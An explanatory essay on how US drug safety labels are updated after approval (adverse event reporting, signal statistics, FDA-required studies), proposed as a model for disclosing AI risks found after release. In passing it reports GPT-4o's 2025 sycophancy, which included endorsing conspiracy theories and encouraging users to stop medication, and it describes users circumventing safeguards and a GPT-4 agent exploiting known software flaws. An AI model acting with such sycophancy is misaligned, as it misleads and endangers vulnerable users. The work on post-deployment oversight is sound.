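# Drug safety labeling changes after approval as a model for disclosing AI risks found after release

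## Drug labels, AI system cards and why risks appear after release

In the United States, a prescription drug's label is a document that states what the drug is for, how to dose it and what harm it can do. The company that sells the drug drafts the label, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, approves it. Revisions continue while the drug is on sale, because some harms are discovered only after doctors have prescribed it to far more people than took it in trials.

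Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar problem. When a developer releases a new model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Weeks or months later, when the model is already in wide use, someone may find a dangerous capability or a failure that isn't in the card. The drug system has dealt with late discoveries for decades and has far more detailed rules for them than AI does.

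### Approval and the label

A company that wants to sell a new drug must first test it in the laboratory and in animals, then in people. It sends the results and a proposed label to the FDA's Center for Drug Evaluation and Research, where physicians, statisticians, chemists and pharmacologists review them. The center does not test the drug itself. According to the FDA's *Development & Approval Process*, approval means that the reviewers have found that the drug's benefits outweigh its known and potential risks for the intended patients. They generally expect two well-designed clinical trials but may accept one if the disease is rare. The acceptable level of risk depends on the illness, so a drug for a fatal disease with no other treatment can be approved despite side effects that would be unacceptable in a drug for a milder condition. Approval is therefore a judgment based on the evidence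 available at the time, and the FDA acknowledges that its reviewers sometimes disagree with the company, or with each other, about what the same data show.

The approved label has several names, including "package insert" and "prescribing information." The FDA's *Requirements on content and format of labeling* (2006) describes it as a compilation of information that the agency approves after thoroughly analyzing the company's application. It is written for doctors and other health care providers; patients may get a separate leaflet or Medication Guide. Newer labels begin with a summary called Highlights and have up to 17 numbered sections in a fixed order, under *Requirements on content and format of labeling* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

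Four parts of the label hold most of the information about harm, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2017) defines each of them. The boxed warning covers the most severe dangers, particularly those that may lead to death or serious injury. The FDA decides whether to require one, usually based on clinical data, though serious toxicity in animals can be enough when there are no clinical data. Contraindications are situations in which the drug should not be used because its risk clearly outweighs any possible benefit. This section lists only known hazards, not theoretical ones. Warnings and precautions cover other clinically significant harms, including infrequent ones if they are serious, and the steps doctors should take in response. FDA guidance helps companies and reviewers decide which hazards are significant enough for this section.

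The fourth part, adverse reactions, is the broadest. It lists unwanted effects when there is some reason to suspect the drug caused them, and it separates those seen in trials from those reported after the drug went on sale. The separation matters because a trial has a known number of participants, so the company can state how often each effect occurred, whereas reports from ordinary practice come from an unknown fraction of an uncertain number of users.

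The company has to update the label when new information makes it inaccurate, false or misleading, and a new warning does not require definite proof that the drug is the cause. The label's Highlights section must list recent major changes to the main sections, each with its month and year, for at least a year, so a doctor who knew the old label can find the changes without rereading the whole label. The section also gives telephone numbers for reporting suspected reactions to the manufacturer or the FDA.

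Safety updates to drug labels after approval are routine. The Duke-Margolis Center for Health Policy's *A Framework for Evaluating the Impact of Prescription Drug Postmarketing Safety Labeling* (2019) cites an analysis of 278 new drugs that the FDA approved between October 2002 and December 2014. Seventy percent of them later gained at least one safety-related addition to their labels. Only about 9 percent of labeling changes concern boxed warnings, so most of what regulators and companies learn after approval appears in less conspicuous sections of the label.

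### What trials cannot show

A drug may cause liver failure even if none of the 3,000 patients who took it in trials developed it. If each patient's risk is p, the chance that none of n patients is affected is (1 − p)^n. At the usual 95 percent confidence, the highest risk consistent with seeing no cases is the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 3,000 patients, the limit is 1 in 1,000. A drug with that risk would injure about 2,000 people if two million took it.

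Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024), in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, describe a case in which a company follows 6,000 patients for six months each (3,000 person-years) and sees no liver failure. The upper limit on the rate of liver failure is then 1 case per 1,000 person-years. If similar patients not taking the drug develop liver failure at a rate of 1 per 100,000 person-years, the trials have ruled out only rates more than 100 times the normal one. Hammad and colleagues add that most trials are large enough to show whether a drug works but too small to settle questions of safety, and that follow-up may end before a slow harm develops.

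Real programs are often smaller than 3,000. In *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval*, Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues (2026) studied 498 medicines that the European Union approved between 2011 and 2023, and counted everyone who had received at least one dose of each before its approval. The median was 333 people for the 176 orphan drugs, which treat rare diseases, and 1,787 for the other 322 medicines. By the rule of three, if no one in groups of those sizes experiences a particular harm, its risk could still be as high as about 1 in 110 and 1 in 600 respectively. A harm that affects 1 patient in 10,000 has roughly a 16 percent chance of appearing at least once among 1,787 people. These are European approvals, but companies commonly submit the same trials to both regulators. The median for all the medicines also fell, from around 1,900 in 2011 to mostly below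 900 from 2017 onward.

Even fewer people take a drug for a long time before it is approved. For drugs used long-term to treat conditions that are not life-threatening, a 1994 international guideline recommends testing in at least 1,000 people, including 300 for six months and 100 for a year. If a harm takes a year to appear, following 100 people for that long can rule out only a risk above 3 in 100. Bouwman and colleagues could confirm that the one-year standard was met for only 73 percent of non-orphan drugs for chronic use, though the public assessment reports gave no one-year figure for 23 of the 154 drugs.

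This arithmetic assumes that trial participants resemble the people who later take the drug, but often they do not. Sliwinski, Miller and Fernandez Lynch (2025), in *Examining equity-related eligibility criteria in clinical trials supporting 2022 US drug approvals*, reviewed the entry rules of the 56 main trials behind 37 new drugs. Forty-five trials excluded adolescents, 30 excluded people who were pregnant or breastfeeding, 11 excluded adults aged 80 and over, 11 had weight limits, and 10 excluded anyone with hepatitis. Many of these exclusions have good reasons, such as protecting a fetus or following the special rules for research on children. But a doctor who later prescribes the drug to an 82-year-old with a damaged liver is going beyond the trial evidence, and a larger trial of younger, healthier people would not have changed that.

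### The system card

An AI model's system card is its closest equivalent to a drug label. The format grew out of the model card, a short standard report on a trained model that Mitchell, Wu, Zaldivar and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). For a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, the card can now be well over a hundred pages long. It typically reports how the model did on tests of dangerous skills, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, how it responded to harmful requests, and which safeguards the developer has added. Many cards also record whether the developer believes the model has crossed any danger threshold in the developer's own safety policy. Some include findings from outsiders who tested the model before release.

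Unlike drug labels, AI system cards have no standard list of sections, so two companies' cards may be hard to compare. The developer chooses the tests, runs most of them and interprets the results. In most places no authority approves the card or the release, even where recent laws require developers to publish or report certain things. The developer therefore decides how the card is worded, whereas an FDA reviewer can refuse a drug label that plays down a risk.

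Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT and Elaine Nsoesie of Boston University proposed labels for AI in health care, modeled on the FDA's drug labels, that would list approved uses, "ingredients," completed studies and side effects. In a September 2024 interview for MIT News' *3 Questions*, Ghassemi argued that AI models are not subject to much of the approval and long-term monitoring that drugs and medical devices go through. She wanted labels to disclose when and where a model's training data came from, and how people should and should not use the model. Developers and the organizations that deploy the models would write the first version, and someone would check their claims before deployment. In health care, she thought federal agencies could help with this. The proposal concerned hospital tools, whose uses are at least partly known in advance. The equivalent of an "indications" section would be much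 harder to write for a general-purpose model, because its range of uses has no such boundary.

### Why AI risks appear after release

Before release, testers can measure only the abilities they manage to draw out of a model with limited time, prompts and tools. After release, many more people try other prompts, connect the model to search engines and programs, or build it into an agent, a system that takes many steps toward a goal without a person directing each one. A low score before release is therefore only a lower bound on the model's ability, which may be much higher.

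GPT-4 is an early example of a large gap between what a developer reports at release and what others find later. In the model's system card, from March 2023, OpenAI judged that it did not improve on existing tools for exploiting software vulnerabilities, partly because it invented facts and could take in only a limited amount of text. Thirteen months later, in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), Fang, Bindu, Gupta and colleagues gave GPT-4 a terminal, web search and a simple agent program, and tested it on 15 real vulnerabilities. These were already public, as they would be before a system's owners install the fix. Given the public description of each vulnerability, the agent exploited 87 percent of them. Two established open-source scanners and the other models in the test exploited none.

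Without descriptions of the flaws, the agent's success rate fell to 7 percent, so it was far better at exploiting known flaws than at finding them. The web search may have found useful material on some of the flaws, and OpenAI had updated GPT-4 in the meantime, so the agent's success cannot be attributed to the tools alone. OpenAI's judgment may have been fair for the model as its testers used it in early 2023, but anyone who relied on the system card a year later would have had the wrong idea of what an attacker could do with GPT-4.

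New users expose other problems. Ghassemi pointed out that models trained in one location tend to do worse in another, and that people can use a flexible model for tasks nobody has evaluated it on. Her example was a model that its developer has tested at turning clinical notes into billing codes, but that a hospital could then use to decide who gets to see a specialist. Doctors call this off-label use when it happens with a drug, and the FDA can require a specific warning about an unapproved use if doctors commonly prescribe the drug that way. Some AI users also deliberately search for ways past the safeguards and share the ones they find, which has no real equivalent in drug trials.

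Testing can also miss rare failures because it covers far fewer conversations than the released service will handle. By the rule of three, a developer that runs 30,000 test conversations without a failure has excluded only failure rates above 1 in 10,000. If the service then handles 100 million conversations a day, there could still be as many as 10,000 failures a day. Test conversations cost far less than trial patients, so a developer can run a million of them. But the rule holds only if the test conversations are a fair sample of what users will later do, and a developer cannot sample uses that do not yet exist. Running more tests of the same kind therefore has the same weakness as adding more young, healthy volunteers to a drug trial.

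Finally, an AI model can change after release, whereas a tablet made this year should contain the same substance as one made at the time of approval. A hosted model, which runs on the servers of its developer or a partner, can receive new training, instructions, tools or safety filters while keeping the same name. Any of these changes may introduce a fault that was absent when the model was tested. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and change it, including by removing its safeguards, and the developer may never find out.

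When a drug's risk emerges after approval, US law lets the company add a warning at once, and since 2007 the FDA has been able to order one. Some US states now require AI developers to report certain incidents, but in most places nobody has to keep a system card accurate as new evidence comes in. When someone finds a serious risk in a model that millions of people already use, who must tell whom, and how soon?

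## How harms are noticed after approval, and how much evidence a new warning needs

Doctors often first notice a harm after a drug's approval in a single patient. A man's skin turns yellow three weeks after he starts a new medicine, for example, and his doctor wonders whether the drug is responsible. US law lets doctors and patients decide whether to report a suspected drug reaction to the manufacturer or the FDA, but it requires manufacturers to report those they learn of.

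### Reports from companies, doctors and patients

The company that holds the FDA's approval for a drug, called the application holder, is responsible for the drug's label. It must promptly review every account of harm it receives from any source, including foreign reports and unpublished papers. Under the eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, it must send the FDA each serious and unexpected case as soon as possible, and no later than 15 calendar days after first receiving the information.

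A reaction is serious if it leads to death, an immediate risk of death, a hospital stay, lasting disability or a birth defect. An event can also count as serious if it needs treatment to prevent one of those outcomes, as with convulsions that a doctor treats without admitting the patient. A reaction is unexpected if it is missing from the current label, even if the label lists a milder, related reaction. For example, hepatic necrosis (death of liver tissue) is unexpected if the label mentions only hepatitis.

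Neither definition depends on what caused the reaction. The reporting duty covers any harmful event associated with the drug's use, including overdose, abuse, withdrawal and a failure of the drug to work. A company can report an event and still deny that its drug caused it, so it has no good reason to delay filing while it disputes the cause. For cases from studies conducted after approval, however, the 15-day duty applies only if the company concludes there is a reasonable possibility that the drug caused the event.

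After the first report, the company has to investigate and send any new information within a further 15 days. The report form has fields for the patient's age, sex and weight, the dose, the lot number and any other medicines. It also has fields for whether the reaction subsided when the patient stopped the drug (dechallenge) and whether it returned when the patient started again (rechallenge). A reaction that subsides and then returns in this way is about the best evidence a single case can provide that the drug caused it.

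The company reports other domestic cases to the FDA every quarter for the first three years after approval, within 30 days of the quarter's end, and then once a year, within 60 days of the approval's anniversary. A death from a reaction already on the label could therefore take about four months to reach the FDA during those first three years, and about fourteen months after that. Once a reaction is added to the label, new cases of it are no longer unexpected, so the company no longer has to report them within 15 days. If a company fails to keep records or file reports, the FDA may withdraw the drug's approval.

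Company reports go into the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS). The FDA's *Postmarketing Adverse Event Reporting Compliance Program* directs companies to file electronically and consumers to report through MedWatch, the agency's public reporting program. FDA staff read individual cases and search the database for drugs and reactions that appear together unusually often.

### The proportional reporting ratio

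The simplest way to run that search is to ask whether a reaction takes up a larger share of one drug's reports than of everyone else's. Suppose that FAERS holds 1,000 reports about a new drug and 100,000 about all other drugs:

| | Liver failure | Any other reaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | a = 30 | b = 970 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | c = 500 | d = 99,500 | 100,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio, [a/(a+b)]/[c/(c+d)], is a reaction's share of the new drug's reports divided by its share of other drugs' reports. Liver failure makes up 3 percent of the new drug's reports and 0.5 percent of other drugs' reports, so the ratio is 0.03/0.005 = 6. The new drug has 30 reports of liver failure, but would have about 5 if it had the usual mix of reactions. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio is about 4.2 to 8.6, so chance is a poor explanation for the excess.

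A common rule of thumb treats a pair as worth investigating if the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three reports, and a chi-squared test of the table gives a value of at least 4. The minimum number of reports matters because small counts make the ratio unreliable. For example, one case of liver failure among a drug's first ten reports would give a ratio of 20. Analysts often use versions of the ratio that adjust it toward 1 when there are few reports.

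The table counts reports but not the people who took the drug, so a ratio of 6 does not show that the drug multiplies the risk of liver failure by six, or that it causes liver failure at all. Thirty cases among 10,000 users would be a serious problem, while thirty among 10 million might be fewer than one would expect in people taking no medicine.

Many cases also go unreported, but this doesn't change the ratio if the same share of cases is reported for every drug and reaction. If doctors report one case in ten throughout, the tenth cancels out and the ratio is still 6. But doctors tend to be more alert to a new drug than to an old one. If they report half of the liver failures that follow the new drug but only a tenth of those that follow older drugs, and report all other reactions at the same rate, the ratio will be roughly five times too high.

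Publicity can have the same effect quickly. Suppose a newspaper runs a story about the drug and liver failure, and doctors send in 60 old cases they had not thought to report. Liver failure now accounts for 90 of 1,060 reports, and the ratio rises from 6 to 17 even though no more patients have fallen ill. Unrelated complaints can lower the ratio. If 2,000 patients instead write in about the taste of the tablets, liver failure falls to 1 percent of the drug's reports and the ratio drops to 2.

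The disease being treated may also be the cause. If the drug treats hepatitis, its users already have damaged livers, and some would have developed liver failure without the drug. A high ratio is therefore a signal, meaning information that suggests a harm but doesn't establish that the drug caused it. Reviewers then go back to the individual cases to check the timing, the patient's other illnesses and medicines, and the results of any dechallenge or rechallenge.

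### Counting users with Sentinel

Insurance claims and medical records contain some of the information that FAERS lacks. In 2007 Congress told the FDA to build a system for finding drug risks in such data, and the FDA built Sentinel. Insurers and health systems keep their records on their own computers, in a common format. The FDA sends them a query, and each partner runs it and returns the results.

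Sentinel can count the people who took a drug as well as those who fell ill. If 30 of 200,000 users of the new drug went to hospital with liver failure, against 10 of 200,000 users of an older drug for the same disease, the rates are 15 and 5 per 100,000 and the relative risk is 3. This is much better evidence of whether the drug causes harm than a reporting ratio of 6. The two groups may still differ in ways the records don't show, and a claim records what an insurer paid for, which can be a crude description of an illness. A new drug also needs time to gain enough users, so Sentinel is better for checking a suspicion than for raising one in the first weeks of sales.

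How much each source contributes depends on how long the drug has been on sale. *Sources of Evidence Triggering and Supporting Safety-Related Labeling Changes* (Croteau, Pinnow, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used the FDA's internal records to follow all 22 drugs approved in 2008 that had a previously unapproved active ingredient. Over ten years, 189 new safety issues were found, affecting 18 of the drugs. The manufacturer's own safety database was the most frequent trigger overall, at 32.3 percent, while FAERS reports accounted for 15.3 percent. But in the first year after approval, FAERS reports were the trigger in 69 percent of cases.

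In the same study, manufacturers initiated 91 of the 134 changes to the adverse reactions section, but the FDA initiated 28 of the 52 changes to warnings and precautions and nine of the ten to boxed warnings. Ten boxed warning changes from one year's drugs are a small sample, but the pattern is what one would expect if companies readily add minor reactions and are slower to propose the warnings most likely to hurt sales.

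### "Reasonable evidence" of a cause

Federal regulations (21 CFR 201.57(c)(6)) require a company to add a clinically significant hazard to the label's warnings and precautions section as soon as it has "reasonable evidence of a causal association" with the drug, even without definite proof. The adverse reactions section has a lower threshold, "some basis to believe" that the drug caused the reaction.

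The FDA discussed the first standard at length in its rule *Supplemental Applications Proposing Labeling Changes for Approved Drugs, Biologics, and Medical Devices* (2008). A wide range of evidence can meet the standard, including evidence too weak to show that the drug more likely than not causes the harm. In principle, a company may therefore have to warn doctors about a reaction that its drug probably does not cause. A warning is also not an admission that the drug has injured anyone, and the FDA does not make that finding by accepting one.

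No one has set a numerical threshold for "reasonable." The FDA wrote that it did not mean to suggest a mathematically precise line between enough evidence and too little, and it declined a request to specify the required degree of certainty. Beasley and Tamura, in an undated document published by INHN, a network for the history of psychiatric drugs, knew of no regulator or drug safety organization that had defined the phrase in a way others could apply. In the liver failure example, the ratio of 6 would probably not be enough alone. Three well-documented cases in which the liver recovered, then failed again when the patient resumed the drug, might well be enough. Competent reviewers can disagree about a wide range of evidence between these two.

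Some of the roughly 20 comments on the proposed rule criticized it on this ground. One commenter argued that proving a cause may take a large trial designed for the purpose, and that a company that preferred silence could claim the rule did not yet allow it to warn. Others wanted a higher threshold for when a company must warn and a lower one for when it may. The FDA refused and applies the same standard to both. In its view, a company breaks the law by leaving out a warning supported by reasonable evidence, and may also break the law by adding a warning without such evidence. A company in doubt should consult the agency.

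The critics had a point about incentives, since a company that holds most of the data can more easily exploit a vague standard to delay a warning. But a fixed requirement, such as a statistically significant result in a trial, would have given companies a far better excuse to wait, and such a trial may never be feasible for a very rare reaction.

### When old data count as new

A company can use a strengthened warning before the FDA approves it only if the change reflects "newly acquired information." 21 CFR 314.3 defines this as data, analyses or other information that the company has not previously submitted to the FDA. New studies, reports of harm and new analyses of old data all qualify if they reveal a risk of a different type, or of greater severity or frequency, than earlier submissions did.

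If the company has already told the FDA about a dozen cases of hepatitis, another dozen at the same rate and severity would add nothing new in this sense. A pooled analysis of the original trials that shows twice the expected rate would count as new, even though every patient in it took the drug years ago. Information that the company had in its files but never sent to the agency also counts. So does material it sent during labeling discussions with the FDA, as long as it then promptly files for the change. The FDA added that last clarification so that companies would not withhold data for fear of losing the right to act on them.

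The other term, "new safety information," concerns the FDA's own power to require a change. The FDA's draft guidance *Safety Labeling Changes* (2025) quotes the statutory definition. The information can come from trials, reports of harm, studies after approval, medical journals, the records network or other scientific data that the agency considers appropriate. It must concern a serious risk, or an unexpected serious risk, that the FDA has become aware of since the drug's approval. A similar provision covers drugs with a special risk management program. Again, the information may rest on "a new analysis of existing information," and the agency reads the whole definition broadly.

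These definitions only partly overlap. A new finding about mild headaches could support a change that a company makes on its own, but it would not let the FDA order one. A 2018 law made clear that the FDA can also order a change over reduced effectiveness if it creates a serious risk. The FDA's example is a second medicine that lowers the amount of a heart drug in the body, so that the patient loses protection against a heart attack.

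Both definitions allow for harms that went unnoticed in existing data. If only data from new patients counted, a company that found an error in its original analysis would have to wait for more people to get hurt before it could use the quickest process for adding a warning.

### The case against too many warnings

In 2008, the FDA gave two reasons not to add a warning at the first hint of trouble. Excessive warnings may deter people from a drug that would help them, and they may overshadow more important warnings. If every warning had a one-in-five chance of being right, four out of five would frighten patients about harms the drug does not cause. Some of those patients would stop treatment, and an untreated disease can do more damage than the suspected reaction.

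Overshadowing happens gradually. When the FDA explained its redesign of drug labels in 2006, it noted that they had become longer and more complex, which made it harder for doctors to find the most critical information. In the figures from Croteau and colleagues, the 22 drugs had 134 changes to the adverse reactions section over ten years, or about six per label, and 52 changes to warnings and precautions, or more than two per label. These come on top of what the label listed at approval, and a doctor may prescribe dozens of drugs.

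An extra line on one label has almost no downside, so a company deciding about its own drug will rarely see a reason to leave it out, particularly if patients might later sue over its absence. The downside appears only when every company does the same, which is the best argument for letting a regulator limit warnings. That argument is weaker as a reason to delay a warning about a grave harm. A reader can ignore a doubtful entry about headaches, but someone who doesn't know that a drug may destroy the liver can't watch for early symptoms. Drug labels partly address this by ranking warnings, so that a suspected mild reaction can go into the long list while the boxed warning stays short.

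### How AI failures come to light

AI developers also learn of failures from several sources, though they have no common database like FAERS. A developer that hosts its own model can study the conversations on its servers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built a tool called Clio that groups chat transcripts by topic and has Claude label the groups, so that staff can spot uses they had not thought to look for. The developer of an open-weight model cannot do this for copies that run on other people's computers.

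Users also notice harms after release. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and people began posting examples of sycophancy, the tendency of a model to flatter users and agree with them. The updated model endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged some users to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) argues that this public reporting worked partly by luck. The examples were funny or shocking enough to spread on Twitter, where likes and reposts gave a rough count of how many people had seen the same fault. At about the same time, Reddit users described relatives whose delusions ChatGPT seemed to feed over weeks of conversation. Those accounts drew no comparably quick response. The problem was harder to fix, but the paper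 suggests that separate personal stories may also have made it easier to treat each as an isolated case.

Outside researchers also find faults, by deliberately attacking a model or through "bug bounties," which pay people for reporting flaws. These programs generally handle reports one at a time. Public databases of AI incidents have a different limitation, because they mostly collect news stories about many different systems. One recent entry, on the New Orleans police using banned facial recognition software, is more about the police department than about how often the software fails.

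Dai and colleagues propose something closer to a drug reporting system. People affected by a specific AI system would report bad experiences to an administrator, who would combine the reports over time and decide in advance what pattern should lead to action. The administrator could be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body. A developer can withdraw a model immediately but can also ignore or hide what it finds. An outside body has less data and no control over the model, though it can bring in journalists and lawyers. Dai and colleagues knew of no such public system in mainstream use for AI. They also expect familiar problems with the data, because people may not know that they can report, may not bother, or may send false reports to damage a product.

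### A drug-report test for AI harms

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, gives a statistical method for testing whether a system harms some group of people more than others, using only reports that arrive one by one. The method compares a group's share of the reports with its share of all users. If young men are 10 percent of users and 30 percent of those reporting harm, they are over-represented by a factor of 3.

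The analyst must decide when the imbalance is too large to be chance. Checking after every report creates many opportunities to mistake chance for a real imbalance, so an ordinary test would raise too many false alarms. One of the paper's solutions works like a series of bets. For each group, the analyst starts with an imaginary dollar and bets against the hypothesis that the group's over-representation is below some limit, say a factor of 2. For a group with 10 percent of users, that hypothesis allows at most 20 percent of reports. With a moderate stake, each report from the group multiplies the money by 1.4, and each other report multiplies it by 0.9. If exactly 20 percent of reports come from the group, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1, so the analyst can expect no profit. If 40 percent do, the average is 1.1 and the money tends to grow.

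Someone who starts with one dollar and makes only fair bets has at most a 1 in 290 chance of ever reaching 290 dollars, by a theorem about such bets. If reaching 290 dollars triggers an alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm among 29 monitored groups is at most 29/290, or 10 percent, however often the analyst checks. The actual method also adjusts the size of each bet as reports come in.

Dai and colleagues tried this on 2021 reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. The reports came from the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, which the FDA runs with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The researchers ran the reports in their original order through three versions of the test, with limits of 2, 2.5 and 3. Every version flagged men aged 18 to 29 first. The fastest would have flagged them on February 22, after 34 reports,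 and the slowest on April 20, after 111. Boys aged 12 to 17 followed in May or June, after 241 to 612 reports, which makes sense because vaccination of children aged 12 to 15 began only in May.

The test was done in hindsight, and the researchers already knew to look for myocarditis. The quickest version has only an approximate guarantee against false alarms. The speed of detection also depended on luck in the order of the reports. When the researchers shuffled the reports 100 times and used a limit of 2, the betting version flagged a group by the hundredth report in about 80 of the shuffles. With the reports in their real order, it needed only 61.

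The test also shares a weakness with the reporting ratio, because an over-represented group may simply report more of the harms it experiences. Dai and colleagues show what one must assume about reporting rates to infer a higher risk anyway. Suppose that a group makes up at least 1.75 times its expected share of reports. If its ratio of reports to actual harms is at most 1.25 times the average, its true risk is at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4 times the average. Anyone who doubts this conclusion has to argue that the group's ratio of reports to harms is more than 1.25 times the average.

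The same method was applied to mortgage decisions, where the harm was the refusal of a qualified applicant, and it recovered known disparities under several assumptions about who would complain. For a chatbot, the groups might be teenagers or people who write in a particular language. The developer of a hosted model usually knows how many people use it, which provides the denominator that FAERS lacks, but may not know their ages. An outside body would have to estimate both the number of users and their ages. Harm to small groups would take longest to detect, because the test finds the larger of two equally harmed groups first.

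### Repeating the failure

A doctor who suspects that a drug harmed a patient cannot observe what would have happened to that patient without it. The closest test is rechallenge, which means giving the patient the drug again, but this is usually unacceptable when the drug may have destroyed part of their liver. Drug safety therefore depends heavily on ratios, records and comparisons between different people.

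With an AI model, a tester can often take the prompt from a user's report and run it again. Answers vary between runs, so a single repetition shows little, but a thousand take hours at most. If the new version gives dangerous medical advice in 40 of 1,000 runs and the old version does so in 2 of 1,000, the update is almost certainly the cause, because nothing else differs between the two sets. Testing whether a model has a dangerous ability at all may take even fewer trials, as in Fang and colleagues' test of GPT-4 on 15 software flaws.

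For failures like these, the "reasonable evidence" standard would allow very little delay, since a competent team with the right material could meet it on the day the report arrived. But Dai and colleagues note that a report may lack what a team needs to reproduce the problem, such as the full transcript. A developer may also have changed a hosted model since the conversation, and a failure that built up over weeks of chats is much harder to recreate than a bad answer to one question.

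Reruns also test only what the model does. They can show that a chatbot agrees with a user who claims to be a prophet, but not whether its agreement made a particular person ill or that person was already becoming ill and would have found encouragement elsewhere. For that, a developer would need the kind of comparison that Sentinel makes possible for drugs, between the share of people who needed psychiatric care after such conversations and the share of otherwise similar people who needed it without having had them.

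## Studies the FDA can require after approval

Reports and insurance records are often enough to raise a suspicion about a drug but not to confirm it or rule it out. For example, if a drug might cause cancer ten years after treatment, few patients will have stayed with the same insurer long enough for their records to show it. In such cases the FDA can order the application holder to study the risk.

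The FDA has had this power since March 25, 2008, when that part of the 2007 law took effect. Before then, according to its *Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments*, it could require studies after approval in a few situations, such as when it had approved a drug early, based on indirect evidence of benefit, when a company had yet to test a drug in children, or when it had approved a drug on animal data because human trials would have been unethical or unfeasible. For most other safety questions, it relied on companies agreeing to do studies.

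### The three purposes and the order of steps

The power comes from section 505(o)(3) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The FDA's *Postmarketing Studies and Clinical Trials* (2019), a draft guidance, sets out three purposes for which the agency can use it:

- to assess a known serious risk, for example by measuring how often it occurs and in which patients;
- to assess a signal of a serious risk, such as an unexplained cluster of liver failure reports;
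- to look for an unexpected serious risk when the available data suggest that there could be one.

The data for the third purpose can come from related drugs. If two drugs of the same type damaged heart valves, the FDA could require the manufacturer of a third drug of that type to check for the same problem before any patients taking it fell ill. The agency can require a study at approval, or later if it learns of new safety information.

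The FDA can require a study only if it finds that adverse event reports and the routine query tools in its Sentinel system will not be enough to answer the safety question. It can require a clinical trial only if it finds that a study will not be enough. In a clinical trial, the investigators decide who receives the drug. "Study" covers all other research, including analyses of medical records, animal experiments and laboratory work. The FDA can make these findings without trying the less demanding methods first.

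Adverse event reports may be enough to assess a rare reaction that appears soon after the first dose and that few people develop for other reasons. The FDA's example is Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a severe skin reaction. Reports are much less useful for assessing heart attacks, which are common among people who don't take the drug.

For Sentinel to be enough, its records must identify the drug's users, the illness and a suitable comparison group. They must also cover other likely causes of the illness, such as smoking, follow patients for long enough, and include enough users. Suppose an illness normally affects 1 person in 10,000 a year and the drug doubles that rate. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, an analyst needs about 7.84 × (p₁ + p₂)/(p₁ − p₂)² people in each group, where p₁ and p₂ are the two risks. That comes to roughly 235,000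 users of the drug and as many non-users, each followed for a year. A new drug may not have that many users, and almost no company could run a trial of that size.

Large databases are the only practical way to study many rare harms. Trials are better when the people who take a drug differ from those who don't in ways that the records miss, because random assignment makes the groups alike on average. Animal studies may be the only way to find out whether a drug can cause cancer, and the FDA could require one without waiting for a Sentinel query.

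Sometimes the first step is enough. McCrohan's *A Dynamic Future in Sight for Drug Labeling* describes how reports and published papers linked oral anticoagulants, which prevent blood clots, to serious uterine bleeding. An analysis in Sentinel supported the link, and in 2021 the FDA required a new warning for the whole class.

### Requirements and commitments

A postmarketing requirement is a study or trial that a law or regulation requires the company to conduct. A postmarketing commitment is a study or trial that the company agrees to in writing but isn't legally required to conduct. Commitments usually concern matters such as manufacturing quality or how often an illness occurs in people who don't take the drug, rather than a suspected serious risk.

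The FDA sends the company a list of proposed studies, with a short reason for each, and marks which ones it intends to require. They then discuss the design, and the company proposes dates for the final protocol, the end of the study and the final report. The FDA can impose a requirement without the company's consent, but the company can appeal.

The FDA measures progress on requirements under section 505(o)(3) against the original dates, even if it later accepts that the company needs more time. A company that misses a date without good cause breaks the law, and the FDA can seek fines of up to $250,000 per violation, with a limit of $1 million in one proceeding. If the violation continues for more than 30 days after a warning, the fines double every 30 days, up to $10 million. A drug with annual sales of $1 billion brings in $10 million in less than four days. The company also loses the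 right to ship the drug across state lines. This penalty is potentially far more severe than the fines, but it is hard to enforce when patients depend on the drug.

Without such obligations, companies tend to study new uses for their drugs. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* covers drugs that the FDA first approved between 2009 and 2012 without requiring new clinical studies or getting companies to promise them. Companies often ran trials of these drugs anyway, but more than 60 percent of the trials tested new uses and only 12 percent dealt exclusively with the original one. Most had no control group. Companies have much more commercial reason to look for new uses than to look for harms in a use the FDA has already approved.

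### How many studies companies finish

The FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms* for fiscal year 2024 gives the position on September 30, 2024. The most useful figures are for studies that the agency set in fiscal year 2018, because companies had had at least six years to work on them:

| Status in September 2024 | Requirements set in 2018 | Commitments set in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
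| Fulfilled | 112 (35%) | 69 (69%) |
| Final report submitted | 19 (6%) | 6 (6%) |
| In progress and on schedule | 33 (10%) | 2 (2%) |
| Not begun, start date still ahead | 13 (4%) | 0 |
| Delayed | 75 (24%) | 10 (10%) |
| Released by the FDA | 64 (20%) | 13 (13%) |
| Total | 316 | 100 |

"Released" means the FDA dropped the obligation because the study was no longer feasible or useful, or because the company had formally withdrawn the application. The agency sometimes replaces a released requirement with a new one. Some of the delayed studies may also not have begun, so more than 13 studies could be unstarted.

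Companies fulfilled voluntary commitments about twice as often as legal requirements. The figures exclude commitments about manufacturing, but the difference probably still reflects how difficult the work was rather than how seriously companies took it. For example, estimating how common an illness is among untreated people is usually easier than running a trial in children.

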